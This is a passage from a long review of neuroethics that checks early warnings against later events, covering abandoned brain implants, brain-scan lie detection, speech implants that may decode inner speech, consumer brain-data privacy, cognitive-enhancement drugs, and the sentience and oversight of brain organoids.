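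The 2026 guidance by van Stuijvenberg and colleagues uses "must" for duties that follow from law, "should" for those from ethical guidelines, and "recommended" for those that rest only on academic literature. Under European law, researchers must tell participants how a trial will end and what will happen to the device. They must not force anyone to have it removed, and there must be insurance or a similar arrangement for harm from the trial. Some form of support after the trial is a "should", but continued access to a device that helps and a plan in case the maker goes bankrupt are only "recommended". Fins had called continuing care and its costs a professional duty 17 years earlier.

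Other recent documents are no stricter. The Australian panel's 11 recommendations have no legal force of their own, and the panel included no current or former user of a neural implant. UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, does not bind companies either. China approved the first invasive brain-computer interface for routine clinical use in March 2026, but Zhao and Lin find a gap in the country's ethics guidelines about what should happen when a user has come to depend on an implant.

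Neuralink, Synchron and Blackrock Neurotech are now competing to bring implants to market. They must obey local laws on trials, but this guidance does not oblige them to support an approved implant for as long as someone has it. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, concludes that studies of abandonment and post-trial duties "do not establish a universal legal rule".

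Better ethics committees would not have helped most of Second Sight's users, because committees review research, not sales. In 2022, Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council suggested that regulators consider asking makers applying for approval how they will manage implants over the long term. Such a plan would cover products as well as trials, but it would still need funding.

### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
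|---|---|---|
| Trial participants lose an implant that helps them because nobody will pay | Fins, 2009; several journals, 2018 and 2019 | Hit, but late |
| A company sells an approved implant and then stops supporting it | No prominent warning known | Miss |
| Abandonment becomes more common as the market grows | Okun and colleagues, 2024 | Undecided |

The first warning was late because the Dobelle project had ended in 2005 and NeuroVista had failed in 2013, well before the subject reached leading journals. Fins wrote in time for NeuroVista's participants, but a single article in a specialist journal does not count as prominent. His warning was right, but too few of the people who paid for trials acted on it.

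The second verdict would change if someone found a prominent early warning about people who receive an implant as ordinary patients. The writers on trials came close, because the same companies often test a device and later sell it. But they assigned the duty to investigators and sponsors, and a patient who receives an approved product has no investigator or sponsor.

Okun's group made an unusually clear forecast that patients "will be increasingly abandoned". Testing it would require a count of the people whose implants have lost support, and no regulator seems to keep one.

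## Mind reading and cognitive enhancement

Neuroethics, the study of moral problems in brain science, took shape around 2002. Its founders feared that machines would read private thoughts and that healthy people would take drugs to become cleverer. They were not thinking about implant makers going bankrupt. In May 2002 the Dana Foundation, which funds brain research, sponsored a conference in San Francisco that popularized the word "neuroethics". The same month *The Economist* warned that neuroscience might threaten privacy and autonomy sooner than genetics did. That November Martha Farah, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the field's problems in *Nature Neuroscience* and sorted them by how new they were and how soon they might arrive.

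### Brain scans and lie detectors

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood, which increases in more active parts of the brain. In 2002 Daniel Langleben and his colleagues reported that certain areas were more active, on average, when volunteers lied about which playing card they held. An average over many volunteers cannot show whether a particular person is lying. But within a few years two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were offering lie-detection scans.

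Ethicists worried that accurate brain-scan tests could expose thoughts people had a right to keep private, and that courts and employers might trust inaccurate ones because the results came from a scanner. In 2007 the Stanford law professor Hank Greely and the neuroethicist Judy Illes proposed banning lie detection by brain scan outside research until a regulator had found it safe and effective.

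The faulty tests caused trouble first. In June 2008 a court in Pune, India, sentenced a student to life in prison for poisoning her former fiancé. The judge cited a test that recorded electrical activity from her scalp while she listened to statements about the crime. Two years later India's Supreme Court ruled that the state may not force anyone to take such a test. That same year, a federal court in Tennessee refused to admit a brain scan by the company Cephos in a fraud case.

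The tests were also easy to beat. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and his colleagues found that an fMRI test for hidden knowledge was right about every volunteer, but its accuracy fell to 33% when volunteers made tiny movements of a finger or toe at the right moments. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* says that an unwilling person can also think about something else, which is harder to detect than deliberate movement.

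Early writers also feared that brain scans would reveal lasting traits, such as personality or prejudice, to employers and insurers. Companies found cheaper ways to learn about these traits. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and his colleagues predicted people's traits from their Facebook likes alone. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time.

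### How a speech implant works

The nearest thing to mind reading today is the speech brain-computer interface (BCI), which researchers are testing in people who have lost the ability to speak. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to record the brain signals. Electrodes that penetrate the brain give the finest detail. Grids on its surface cover a wider area, and a device inside a blood vessel requires less surgery but picks up a weaker signal.

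One of the most experienced users is a man known as T15, who is paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to talk, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. A synthetic voice that resembles his old one can read them aloud.

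*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participant T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Everyday conversation was harder, and there he marked 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13% himself, and rated some others as only mostly correct.

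That sentence illustrates a problem with using decoded speech as evidence of what a person thinks. The language model fills gaps with probable English, so a fluent sentence may come more from the model than from the speaker's brain. T15 can see the mistake and correct it, but a private thought leaves no outside record, so the person cannot prove the decoder wrong. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) makes this point about decoded mental images.

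### Can an implant hear what its user only thinks?

T15 has to try to speak, which is tiring but seemed to protect his privacy, because researchers had reason to think that imagined speech largely bypassed the brain's speech-motor areas. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* cites evidence that imagined speech produces only weak signals there. But one of the 19 developers who took part in discussions in 2022 for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024) warned that a speech BCI might pick up its user's internal monologue.

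*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) quoted that warning and tested it in four people, including T15. Imagining a word produced a weaker version of the pattern that appeared in the motor cortex when the person tried to say it. Three of the participants then imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder identified the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

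These participants were cooperating, so the team also looked for inner speech nobody had asked for. One woman memorised a row of three arrows, then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to repeat something like "up, right, up" to herself, and they could partly decode the sequence from her speech area. They could not decode it when she memorised a drawn line instead, which called for the same hand movements but no words. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

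When Kunz and colleagues asked people to think freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. The team chose not to publish the few plausible phrases because it could not tell whether they matched what the person had been thinking.

The team also tested two safeguards. It trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. It also built a lock meant to open only when the user thought of a keyword, and this was right 98.75% of the time. That is good for a first attempt, but it still means about one error in every 80 attempts.

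Results also vary greatly from person to person. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two people with electrodes in a different brain area imagined saying eight words, two of them invented. A real-time decoder identified the word 79% of the time for one person and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

### Decoding without surgery

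Nobody can secretly implant electrodes in a person's brain, so the feared surveillance would need methods that work from outside the skull. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes the best-known success. Three people listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner while researchers built a separate decoder for each. The decoders then produced the gist of new stories. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Researchers could also use the decoders to identify which of five short stories a person was imagining.

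A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and people could stop their own decoder from working by silently naming animals. They also had to lie still in a scanner that isn't portable. A later method, *Mind captioning*, generates descriptions of videos that people have watched or are recalling. Its developer calls it an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content.

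Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through the scalp. It is cheap and portable, but its signal is much poorer. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a five-word vocabulary. Decoders identified silently read words 30% to 40% of the time, against 20% by chance, but did essentially no better than chance on inner speech. Marquardt and colleagues then recorded one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories for 49 hours. Their decoder identified words reliably better than chance and kept improving with more data. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), by a Meta-led team, reports a similar improvement in recordings from 723 people.

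Reading and listening are easier to study than spontaneous thought because researchers know which word the person saw or heard, and when. To train a decoder on spontaneous thoughts, they would need a precise record of what someone was thinking at each moment, which they could get only from a device that could already read thoughts.

The need for hours of brain data from each person may not protect people for much longer. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a system that uses fMRI scans to decode what people are looking at, without retraining for each new person. It has worked only on images that willing volunteers actually saw, and *Seeing Without Seeing* treats the threat to consent as a future concern.

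Researchers disagree about how reassuring the current limits are. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) think the risk depends on which brain areas a decoder reads. Motor areas are most active when someone is trying to speak, whereas the areas that handle meaning are also active when a person watches a film or thinks privately. Decoders that target meaning are therefore riskier, but Sankaran and Chiong oppose banning them because some patients have damaged motor areas and may have no other option. *Promises but Also Perils* argues, however, that a method built to help patients may later serve other purposes. This worry has some precedent. In the 1970s, according to Sankaran and Chiong, the American government funded research on brain surgery and electrical stimulation as ways to control urban unrest.

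### The headset and the senator

In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) distinguishes decoding thoughts from using brain data to infer traits, such as a person's risk of depression or ability to concentrate. A company can infer such traits without knowing what the person is thinking. Consumer EEG headsets, which are marketed as measuring focus or stress, fall into the second category.

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought a headset that records brain activity from the American company Emotiv. He had campaigned for the 2021 amendment that made Chile the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He sued, and on 9 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. The court also held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use customers'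 data for research, even if it removed their names first.

Emotiv was not unusual. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, examined the policies of 30 companies that sell such devices and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' brain data with no meaningful limits. Some people had little choice about wearing the devices. In 2019 a Chinese primary school put headbands on pupils to measure their attention and sent the results to teachers and parents. Local officials stopped the practice after public outcry.

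American states have begun to regulate brain data. Colorado and California added it to the sensitive categories in their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025. But Colorado's law covers brain data only if a company uses it, or means to use it, to identify someone, and California's leaves out anything a company infers from other kinds of data. In a non-binding recommendation in 2025, UNESCO advised against non-medical use of neurotechnology in children and warned against using it to monitor workers' productivity.

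### Was the warning too early?

Few of the early writers said when mind reading would arrive. More than twenty years later, nobody has shown that a machine can read an unwilling person's thoughts, so anyone who expected it within a decade was wrong. Because the harm has still not come, this is not a timing error.

Legislators have passed laws on decoding thoughts before the practice has caused harm. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that rules are easiest to introduce at this stage, before an industry depends on breaking them, but legislators who act this early risk regulating the wrong thing. Most of the new laws define what they protect by where the data comes from, so a company that guesses someone's mood from their typing escapes rules that would apply if it used a headset. Ienca proposes requiring consent for each purpose when a device decodes thoughts, and limiting what companies may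 do with inferences about traits.

If anything, the law on headset data came late, since Emotiv already had Girardi's recordings when he sued. It is still unclear how much harm collecting such data does, because nobody has documented an insurer or employer using it to turn someone down.

### Drugs to make healthy people cleverer

The other prominent fear concerned drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine (Adderall), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, which treats excessive sleepiness. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics worried in *Beyond Therapy* that such drugs would diminish the value of achievement and pressure people to keep up with those who used them.

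In December 2008 Greely, Farah and five colleagues published a more welcoming commentary in *Nature*, "Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy". They argued that mentally competent adults should be free to use the drugs, but they were concerned about safety, coercion and fairness. Employers or schools might demand that people take the drugs, and students who could afford them might do better in exams. They suggested that a school could make exams fairer by offering the drugs to everyone. They cited surveys in which nearly 7% of American students had used stimulants without a prescription, and up to 25% had done so in the past year on some campuses.

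Estimates of how many people use stimulants to improve their thinking vary widely, mainly because of who answers the survey. The Global Drug Survey, which recruits online and attracts people interested in drugs, found that 14% of respondents in 15 countries had done so in 2017, up from 5% in 2015. Using a representative survey of American adults from 2015 and 2016, Wilson Compton and his colleagues found that about 2% had misused prescription stimulants in the past year. Just over half of those, or roughly 1% of adults, gave concentration or alertness as their main reason.

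The drugs do little to improve healthy people's cognition. In 2020 Carl Roberts and his colleagues combined the results of placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Methylphenidate helped more on some tasks, improving recall by about 0.4 standard deviations.

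Tests of memory and attention may also be a poor guide to how the drugs affect harder work. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues gave 40 people a puzzle that involved choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit a weight limit. On any of the three drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but the quality of their moves fell. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Users may not notice when a drug fails to help them. In an earlier trial by Farah's group, people on amphetamine thought they had performed better, though they showed no improvement on most of the tests.

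In 2010 Boris Quednow, a pharmacologist and psychologist in Zurich, called the discussion of cognitive enhancement a "phantom debate". He argued that ethicists were debating the consequences of drugs that did not exist, and that the drugs people did take were neither very effective nor new. Students had been taking amphetamines since the 1930s. Journalists helped to exaggerate the issue. Brad Partridge and his colleagues analysed 142 newspaper articles from 2008 to 2010 and found that 94% described the use of drugs for cognitive enhancement as common, increasing or both.

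Defenders of the debate reply that people take the drugs because they believe they work, so the side effects and social pressure are real even if the benefits are small. They add that ethicists should prepare for a more effective drug. Greely's group had asked for research on who used the drugs and what effects they had, and Farah wrote in *Science* in 2015 that the answers were still largely unknown.

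The first reply is a good argument for health warnings but does little to support the fear of unfairness, because a drug that barely helps can't give anyone much of an advantage. The second is reasonable, though no drug that works much better has appeared since 2008. The fear of coercion has the strongest evidence, which comes from the armed forces. After two American pilots mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan in April 2002, killing four, the pilots' lawyers said the air force had pressured their clients to take amphetamines. This happened before most ethicists wrote about the danger, and researchers have not documented such pressure spreading to ordinary workplaces.

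### A forecast from 2014

Farah later became wary of distant scenarios herself. In *Minds, motherboards, and money*, Attiah and Farah (2014) divided the future of BCIs into three eras, each with its own problems. BCIs would be research devices in the near term, routine treatments in the medium term, and a common way to enhance healthy brains in the long term. They argued that dramatic long-term worries, such as mind reading and a merged group mind, drew attention away from dull but urgent questions about money and ownership.

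The article's near-term list can be compared with events up to 2026, though it includes no dates or probabilities. The article was not prominent enough to count as foresight.

| Near-term concern in 2014 | What happened by 2026 | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers conduct trials | Some participants lost implants that helped them | Partly right, but the article did not mention losing support |
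| Profit decides which devices companies develop | Second Sight dropped its retinal implant for one that could help more people; speech BCIs advanced for a small group of patients | Partly right |
| Ownership of inventions holds back progress | Companies may legally shelve a device, and legal obstacles may stop outsiders from repairing one | Unclear |
| Funders shape research priorities | An American public programme, the BRAIN Initiative, paid for much of the work on speech BCIs | Right about the influence, but the result was mostly good |

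The speech brain-computer interface (BCI) does not fit the warning about profit well. Sankaran and Chiong doubt that sales to so few patients can repay the investment still needed, so a purely commercial field might have neglected these patients, but public money made up the shortfall. Sankaran and Chiong add that the small market also makes some people suspect that companies really want the data.

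Attiah and Farah were less accurate about the order of the eras. They placed mind reading in the long term, when healthy people would routinely have brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), but Kunz and colleagues partly decoded uninstructed inner speech while speech BCIs were still research devices. Attiah and Farah also left out consumer headsets, which Emotiv was already selling.

It is hard to test whether distant worries crowd out near ones. The developers whom van Stuijvenberg and colleagues interviewed discussed inner monologues and abandoned trial participants in the same conversations, so the two can coexist. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of BCIs in the care of older people, gives slightly more support to the idea that distant worries crowd out near ones. Of the studies it included, 28% discussed privacy and 26% personhood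 and identity, but only 10% dealt with cost and access.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that many of the concerns in this literature are still predictions. These include the accidental decoding of inner speech, personality change in BCI users and cognitive enhancement. They consider infections from implants and the difficulty of obtaining informed consent already well documented. The distinction is useful, but their review is careless in places. They give two different totals for the studies they included, and they report quality ratings for those studies in one section but state in another that they did not assess quality.

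### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Courts trust brain-based lie tests that have not been shown to work | Greely and Illes, 2007 | Hit, narrowly |
| Machines read people's thoughts against their will | Neuroethicists, from 2002 | Undecided |
| Brain scans reveal people's private traits to companies | Neuroethicists, from 2002 | Different route |
| Companies collect users' brain data without proper consent | Ienca and others, 2017 and 2018 | Hit |
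| Enhancement drugs give users an unfair advantage and force others to keep up | President's Council, 2003; Greely and colleagues, 2008 | False alarm |

The first prediction was only narrowly correct because the Indian test used EEG, whereas Greely and Illes wrote mainly about fMRI, and because other courts excluded such evidence. The correct prediction about brain data rests on articles in leading journals. Rafael Yuste and his colleagues called for strict consent rules in *Nature* in 2017, and Ienca and two co-authors wrote about consumer devices in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2018.

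Thought reading could still turn out to be a case of "averted harm". Kunz and colleagues built their safeguards in response to the worry about inner speech, and the participant T15 can already turn on a privacy mode that stops his system from recording data. But the best protection at present is that decoders work badly on people who do not cooperate.

The warnings were a false alarm only for the drugs now available. A pill that raised exam scores by a full standard deviation would revive both fears and make the 2008 commentary worth rereading.

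## Brain organoids and embryo models

Since 2013, ethicists have asked whether brain tissue in a laboratory dish could develop a mind. Their warning came early, when the tissue was still the size of a lentil, but nobody yet knows how to find out whether it is right. Biologists have meanwhile turned stem cells into structures that resemble whole embryos, and scientists have already rewritten their guidelines to deal with them.

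### How to grow a piece of brain

A brain organoid usually starts as skin or blood cells that researchers have turned back into stem cells. They gather the stem cells into a ball, add chemicals that steer them towards nerve tissue, set the ball in a supporting gel and keep it in a nutrient bath. The cells then largely arrange themselves. New cells form in some zones and neurons mature in layers around them, much as they do in a first- or second-trimester fetus, according to *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells*. Researchers can let several brain regions develop at once or steer the cells towards one, such as the cortex. They can also fuse organoids of different regions into an "assembloid".

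*Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, puts the typical organoid at several million cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients reach only the outer layers, and the cells in the middle die. They also have no body and normally no senses. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age—but still have room to grow* (2026) adds that they remain immature and vary from one to the next. The oldest on record reached five years, and Cottier's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* describes signs that organoids mature over that time as a real brain would.

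The small size of brain organoids is less reassuring than it seems, because a honeybee can learn and find its way home with only about a million neurons. Organoids differ from bee brains mainly in lacking organisation and sensory input, and researchers are working to add both.

### The warnings, from 2013 to 2021

Madeline Lancaster, Jürgen Knoblich and their colleagues in Vienna described the first human organoids with several brain regions in 2013. They grew some from the cells of a patient with microcephaly, a condition in which the brain stays too small, and found that this tissue stopped expanding too early. Ethicists began almost at once to discuss whether such tissue might become sentient, which the Nuffield report defines as being able to have feelings such as pain or joy.

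Worries about putting human brain cells into animals are older than those about brain organoids. In 2005 Mark Greene and a group of scientists and ethicists discussed grafts into monkeys and apes in *Science*. They listed factors that might make a graft more likely to alter the animal's mind, including the share of human cells, the size of the animal's brain and the animal's age at the transplant.

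*Nature* published the best-known warning about organoids in April 2018. In *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue*, Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues (2018) asked whether tissue that appeared to have experiences would deserve the protections given to human or animal research subjects. Greely (2018) recalled that the article grew out of a workshop at Duke University in May 2017. According to NeuWriteSD's *The ethics of human brain surrogacy* (2018), the group thought human-like awareness was highly unlikely in existing tissue but expected the chance of pain, pleasure or memory to become "less remote" as models grew larger and more complex.

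The group also raised practical questions, including who owns an organoid, what say the cell donor should have in its use, and whether scientists should avoid putting human brain cells into chimpanzees or monkeys (Medical Xpress, 2018). The group gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can say when its main warning should have come true.

In *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, Greely later described the problem as a dilemma. Scientists use organoids because most experiments on living human brains would be unethical, but the more closely an organoid resembles a brain, the more the same objections apply to it.

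Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, found that American and Australian regulations covered where the cells came from but set no limits based on what an organoid might feel.

A committee of the US National Academies was calmer in its report, which Heidt's *New report dissects ethics of emerging human brain cell models* dates to 8 April 2021. The report covered organoids, transplants and mixtures of human and animal brain cells. The committee thought it extremely unlikely that organoids would be conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future. It judged existing oversight adequate for now, but wanted regulators to look again as the models became more complex.

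### Brain waves, rats and mice

The first striking evidence in this discussion came in 2019, when Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and their colleagues in San Diego grew cortical organoids on plates of electrodes and recorded their activity for about ten months. The neurons first fired in isolated bursts, then in regular waves, and eventually in less predictable patterns. The team compared these patterns with brain recordings from 39 babies born prematurely, at ages between 24 and 38 weeks after conception, and trained a program to estimate a baby's age from features such as the length of the bursts and the gaps between them. When they applied the program to older organoids, its estimates tended to rise with the organoids' true age.

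The result suggests that some of the timing of early brain activity comes from the tissue itself, without a body or a womb. It doesn't show that an organoid works like a baby's brain, because the program used only a few features, and electrodes recorded the babies' brain activity through the skull but touched the organoids directly.

Transplants give organoids the blood supply and senses they lack in a dish. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca and his team at Stanford put human cortical organoids into newborn rats whose immune systems could not reject them. They chose the part of the rat cortex that handles touch. Over three months the grafts grew about ninefold and came to fill roughly a third of one side of the brain. Some of the human neurons fired when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. (*Nature* published an *Author Correction* (2026) to the paper in August 2026.)

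The team also engineered the human neurons to fire in response to blue light, which it delivered through an optical fibre. Thirsty rats got water if they licked a spout while the blue light was on. After about two weeks of training, they licked when the blue light came on but not when a red one did, which showed that they had learned to use a signal from the human cells. They did no better than other rats on memory tests.

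Pașca's laboratory went further in a study that *Nature* published on 16 September 2026. The researchers engineered mice to lack most of their cortex and hippocampus, which removed about half the brain, and put four human organoids into the space soon after the mice were born. According to The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026), they used the animals to study how a lack of oxygen, a cause of cerebral palsy, affects a developing brain.

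The mice moved fairly normally but differed from ordinary mice in coordination and working memory. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher in Munich, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that human and mouse cells had clearly connected, but that nobody had shown the connections worked like those in a mature cortex.

Most ethicists had feared that human cells would make an animal cleverer or more human. Lavazza (2026) raises a different concern in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, that a mouse that loses most of its cortex may still suffer but no longer show distress in ways researchers recognise. Mice with human grafts spent less time in the middle of a dark chamber than either comparison group, which researchers usually read as a possible sign of anxiety. All the groups pulled away from heat and touch in much the same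 way, but an animal can do this by reflex, whatever it feels. Breeding the mice also required killing most littermates with a normal cortex so that they would not compete for food.

### The neurons that played Pong

The loudest dispute over sentience concerned a flat layer of cells rather than an organoid. In October 2022 Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and his colleagues reported in *Neuron* that they had taught about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, grown on a chip covered with electrodes, to play the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled the ball's position through the location and rate of their pulses, and activity in other areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

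The team trained the cells using a theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. The cells received a brief, regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Within about five minutes of play, the cultures were hitting the ball more often, while cultures without this feedback did not improve. The trained cultures' rallies were still short, and a person would have beaten them easily.

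The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan's team defined sentience as responding to sensory input through internal processes that adapt. By that definition, a thermostat that learns when its owner gets home is arguably sentient too. Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal in 2023 that such language went beyond the evidence and could mislead the public. Kagan's team replied, correctly, that it had stated its definition openly. But most readers of a headline take "sentience" to mean feeling, which the experiment did not test for.

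### Why no test settles the question

The best-developed candidate for a test of consciousness is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which doctors devised for patients who cannot respond. They send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. The recording compresses well in dreamless sleep, when the response is simple, but badly in a waking brain, where the response varies from place to place and moment to moment. In a 2016 study of 150 people, a cut-off of 0.31 on the index's scale of 0 to 1 correctly separated the states in which they reported being conscious from those in which they did not.

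*Organoids*, a systematic review of the ethical literature, finds that many authors suggest using the PCI on organoids. But the cut-off comes from people who could say afterwards whether they had been aware of anything, which no organoid can do. An organoid might score high because its activity is complicated, without experiencing anything, or score low despite having some simple feeling that adults never have on its own. Farahany and Greely's group made a similar point in 2018, writing that the electrical signs of consciousness in adults "don't necessarily translate to infants, animals or experimental brain surrogates" (quoted in Gulf Times' *Ethical posers*).

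A comparison with premature babies has the same weakness, since scientists disagree about when a baby first becomes conscious.

Researchers can also ask whether an organoid meets the conditions set by a theory of consciousness, but the theories disagree. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, so even a small organoid might be slightly conscious. Global workspace theory requires a system that shares information widely among processes such as perception, memory and decision-making, and an organoid has no such system. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* reports that many researchers doubt organoids will become conscious soon, although several theories imply that existing ones could be.

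Researchers face a similar problem with animals, but they can observe how animals behave. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch assessed crabs and octopuses by eight criteria, some about the nervous system and some about behaviour, such as whether an injured animal tends its wound. Organoids offer no such behaviour to observe, and evidence from their structure can mislead. In 2025 Pașca's laboratory linked four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries touch and pain signals to the cortex. The fact that the model carries signals is not enough to show that it feels anything, because the nerves of an anaesthetised patient also carry signals while the patient feels nothing.

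Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist in Bochum, is more hopeful. She thinks researchers can test whether a clump of cells has a mind even though they cannot ask it (Weiler 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*).

Some ethicists would rather decide what to do without waiting to learn whether organoids can suffer. Koplin and Savulescu proposed setting limits by comparing an organoid with a fetus at the same stage of development. Birch and Heather Browning suggested bringing organoids under the laws on animal research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants a list of warning signs that would prompt extra ethical review, such as unusual complexity, links to sensors or transplants into very young animals. This seems the most practical approach, because a committee can check whether an organoid has sensors attached. It still leaves open how large a chance of suffering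 should stop an experiment.

### What had gone wrong by 2026

The problems that have already arisen are more ordinary. Cell donors usually sign a broad consent form covering future research in general. A cell line can last for decades, and a person who gave a skin sample in 2010 could hardly have imagined someone connecting the resulting neurons to a computer. The Nuffield report notes that such uses would have been hard to foresee even a few years ago. Donors may withdraw their consent, but in practice they often can't once a laboratory has turned their tissue into a cell line.

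In American interviews, some people felt that donors remain connected to organoids grown from their cells. These people would presumably want to be asked before their cells were used this way, though many other donors might not mind. Biobanks could let donors choose among types of research, or contact them about each new use. Both options cost money, and some donors would rather not hear from the biobank again.

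Exaggeration is the best-documented problem. Reporters have written of "Frankenstein robots" and of a tiny brain that can "see", and scientists have used the terms "mini-brains" and "organoid intelligence". *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a typical case. A robot scanned each letter and turned it into a pattern of electrical pulses, which the researchers sent to the organoids. The organoids responded differently to different letters, but ordinary machine-learning software identified the letters from those responses. The software was right about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with several.

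News coverage has also favoured the most distant problem. *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* (Presley, Samsa and Dubljević, 2022) found that 61% of sampled articles discussed artificial consciousness, while 5% discussed ownership. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue that the ethical debate is too speculative and should focus more on immediate issues, such as how researchers use AI to analyse organoid data. Frederic Gilbert, one of these colleagues, had made the same complaint about deep brain stimulation.

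Companies now sell neurons as computing equipment. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a machine containing living neurons, for about $35,000. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents remote access to neural cultures for around $1,000 a month, and customers do not have to say why they want it. The neurons are very unlikely to suffer, and for now the customers are mostly researchers. But if the cultures became complex enough for suffering to be a concern, people outside the companies might not know what customers were doing to them.

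British law offers little guidance on this research. The Human Tissue Act of 2004 followed a scandal over hospitals that kept dead patients' organs without permission. It covers tissue taken from the body but not material grown outside it, such as organoids. Britain's embryo regulator loses authority once scientists have taken an embryo apart for its stem cells. British guidance on putting human material into animals dates from 2011, before the first human brain organoids were grown.

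### Calls for a permanent watch

In November 2025 Pașca, Greely and 15 colleagues argued in *Science* that occasional reports were no longer enough and called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. That month 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar to discuss what that process might look like. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes their plan for a system that would spread authority across regions, track new experiments, write practical guidance and train review committees, with funding for five to ten years. The participants also asked how to stop clinics from selling "organoid therapy" to desperate patients, as others had sold stem cells, and this time the question came before the trade existed.

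No international body has such powers yet. In *From Principles to Practice*, Montojo (2026) treats the September mouse study as a reason to act quickly, because review committees still lack clear advice on when to call in outside experts.

The Nuffield Council thinks a new law on organoids would be premature, since it finds no evidence that present models can feel anything. It prefers guidance, better records and regular review. In October 2026 it announced an alliance of British regulators, funders and tissue banks to write the guidance (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026). This approach follows Collingridge's advice to choose measures that are easy to correct, but it relies on voluntary cooperation, and a company that sells neurons online has little reason to join.

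### Embryo models and the 14-day limit

Embryo research had a clear limit long before scientists could reach it. In many countries, they may not grow a human embryo for more than 14 days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. It appears at about two weeks, before any nervous system, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. For decades the limit had almost no effect, because embryos died in the laboratory after about a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

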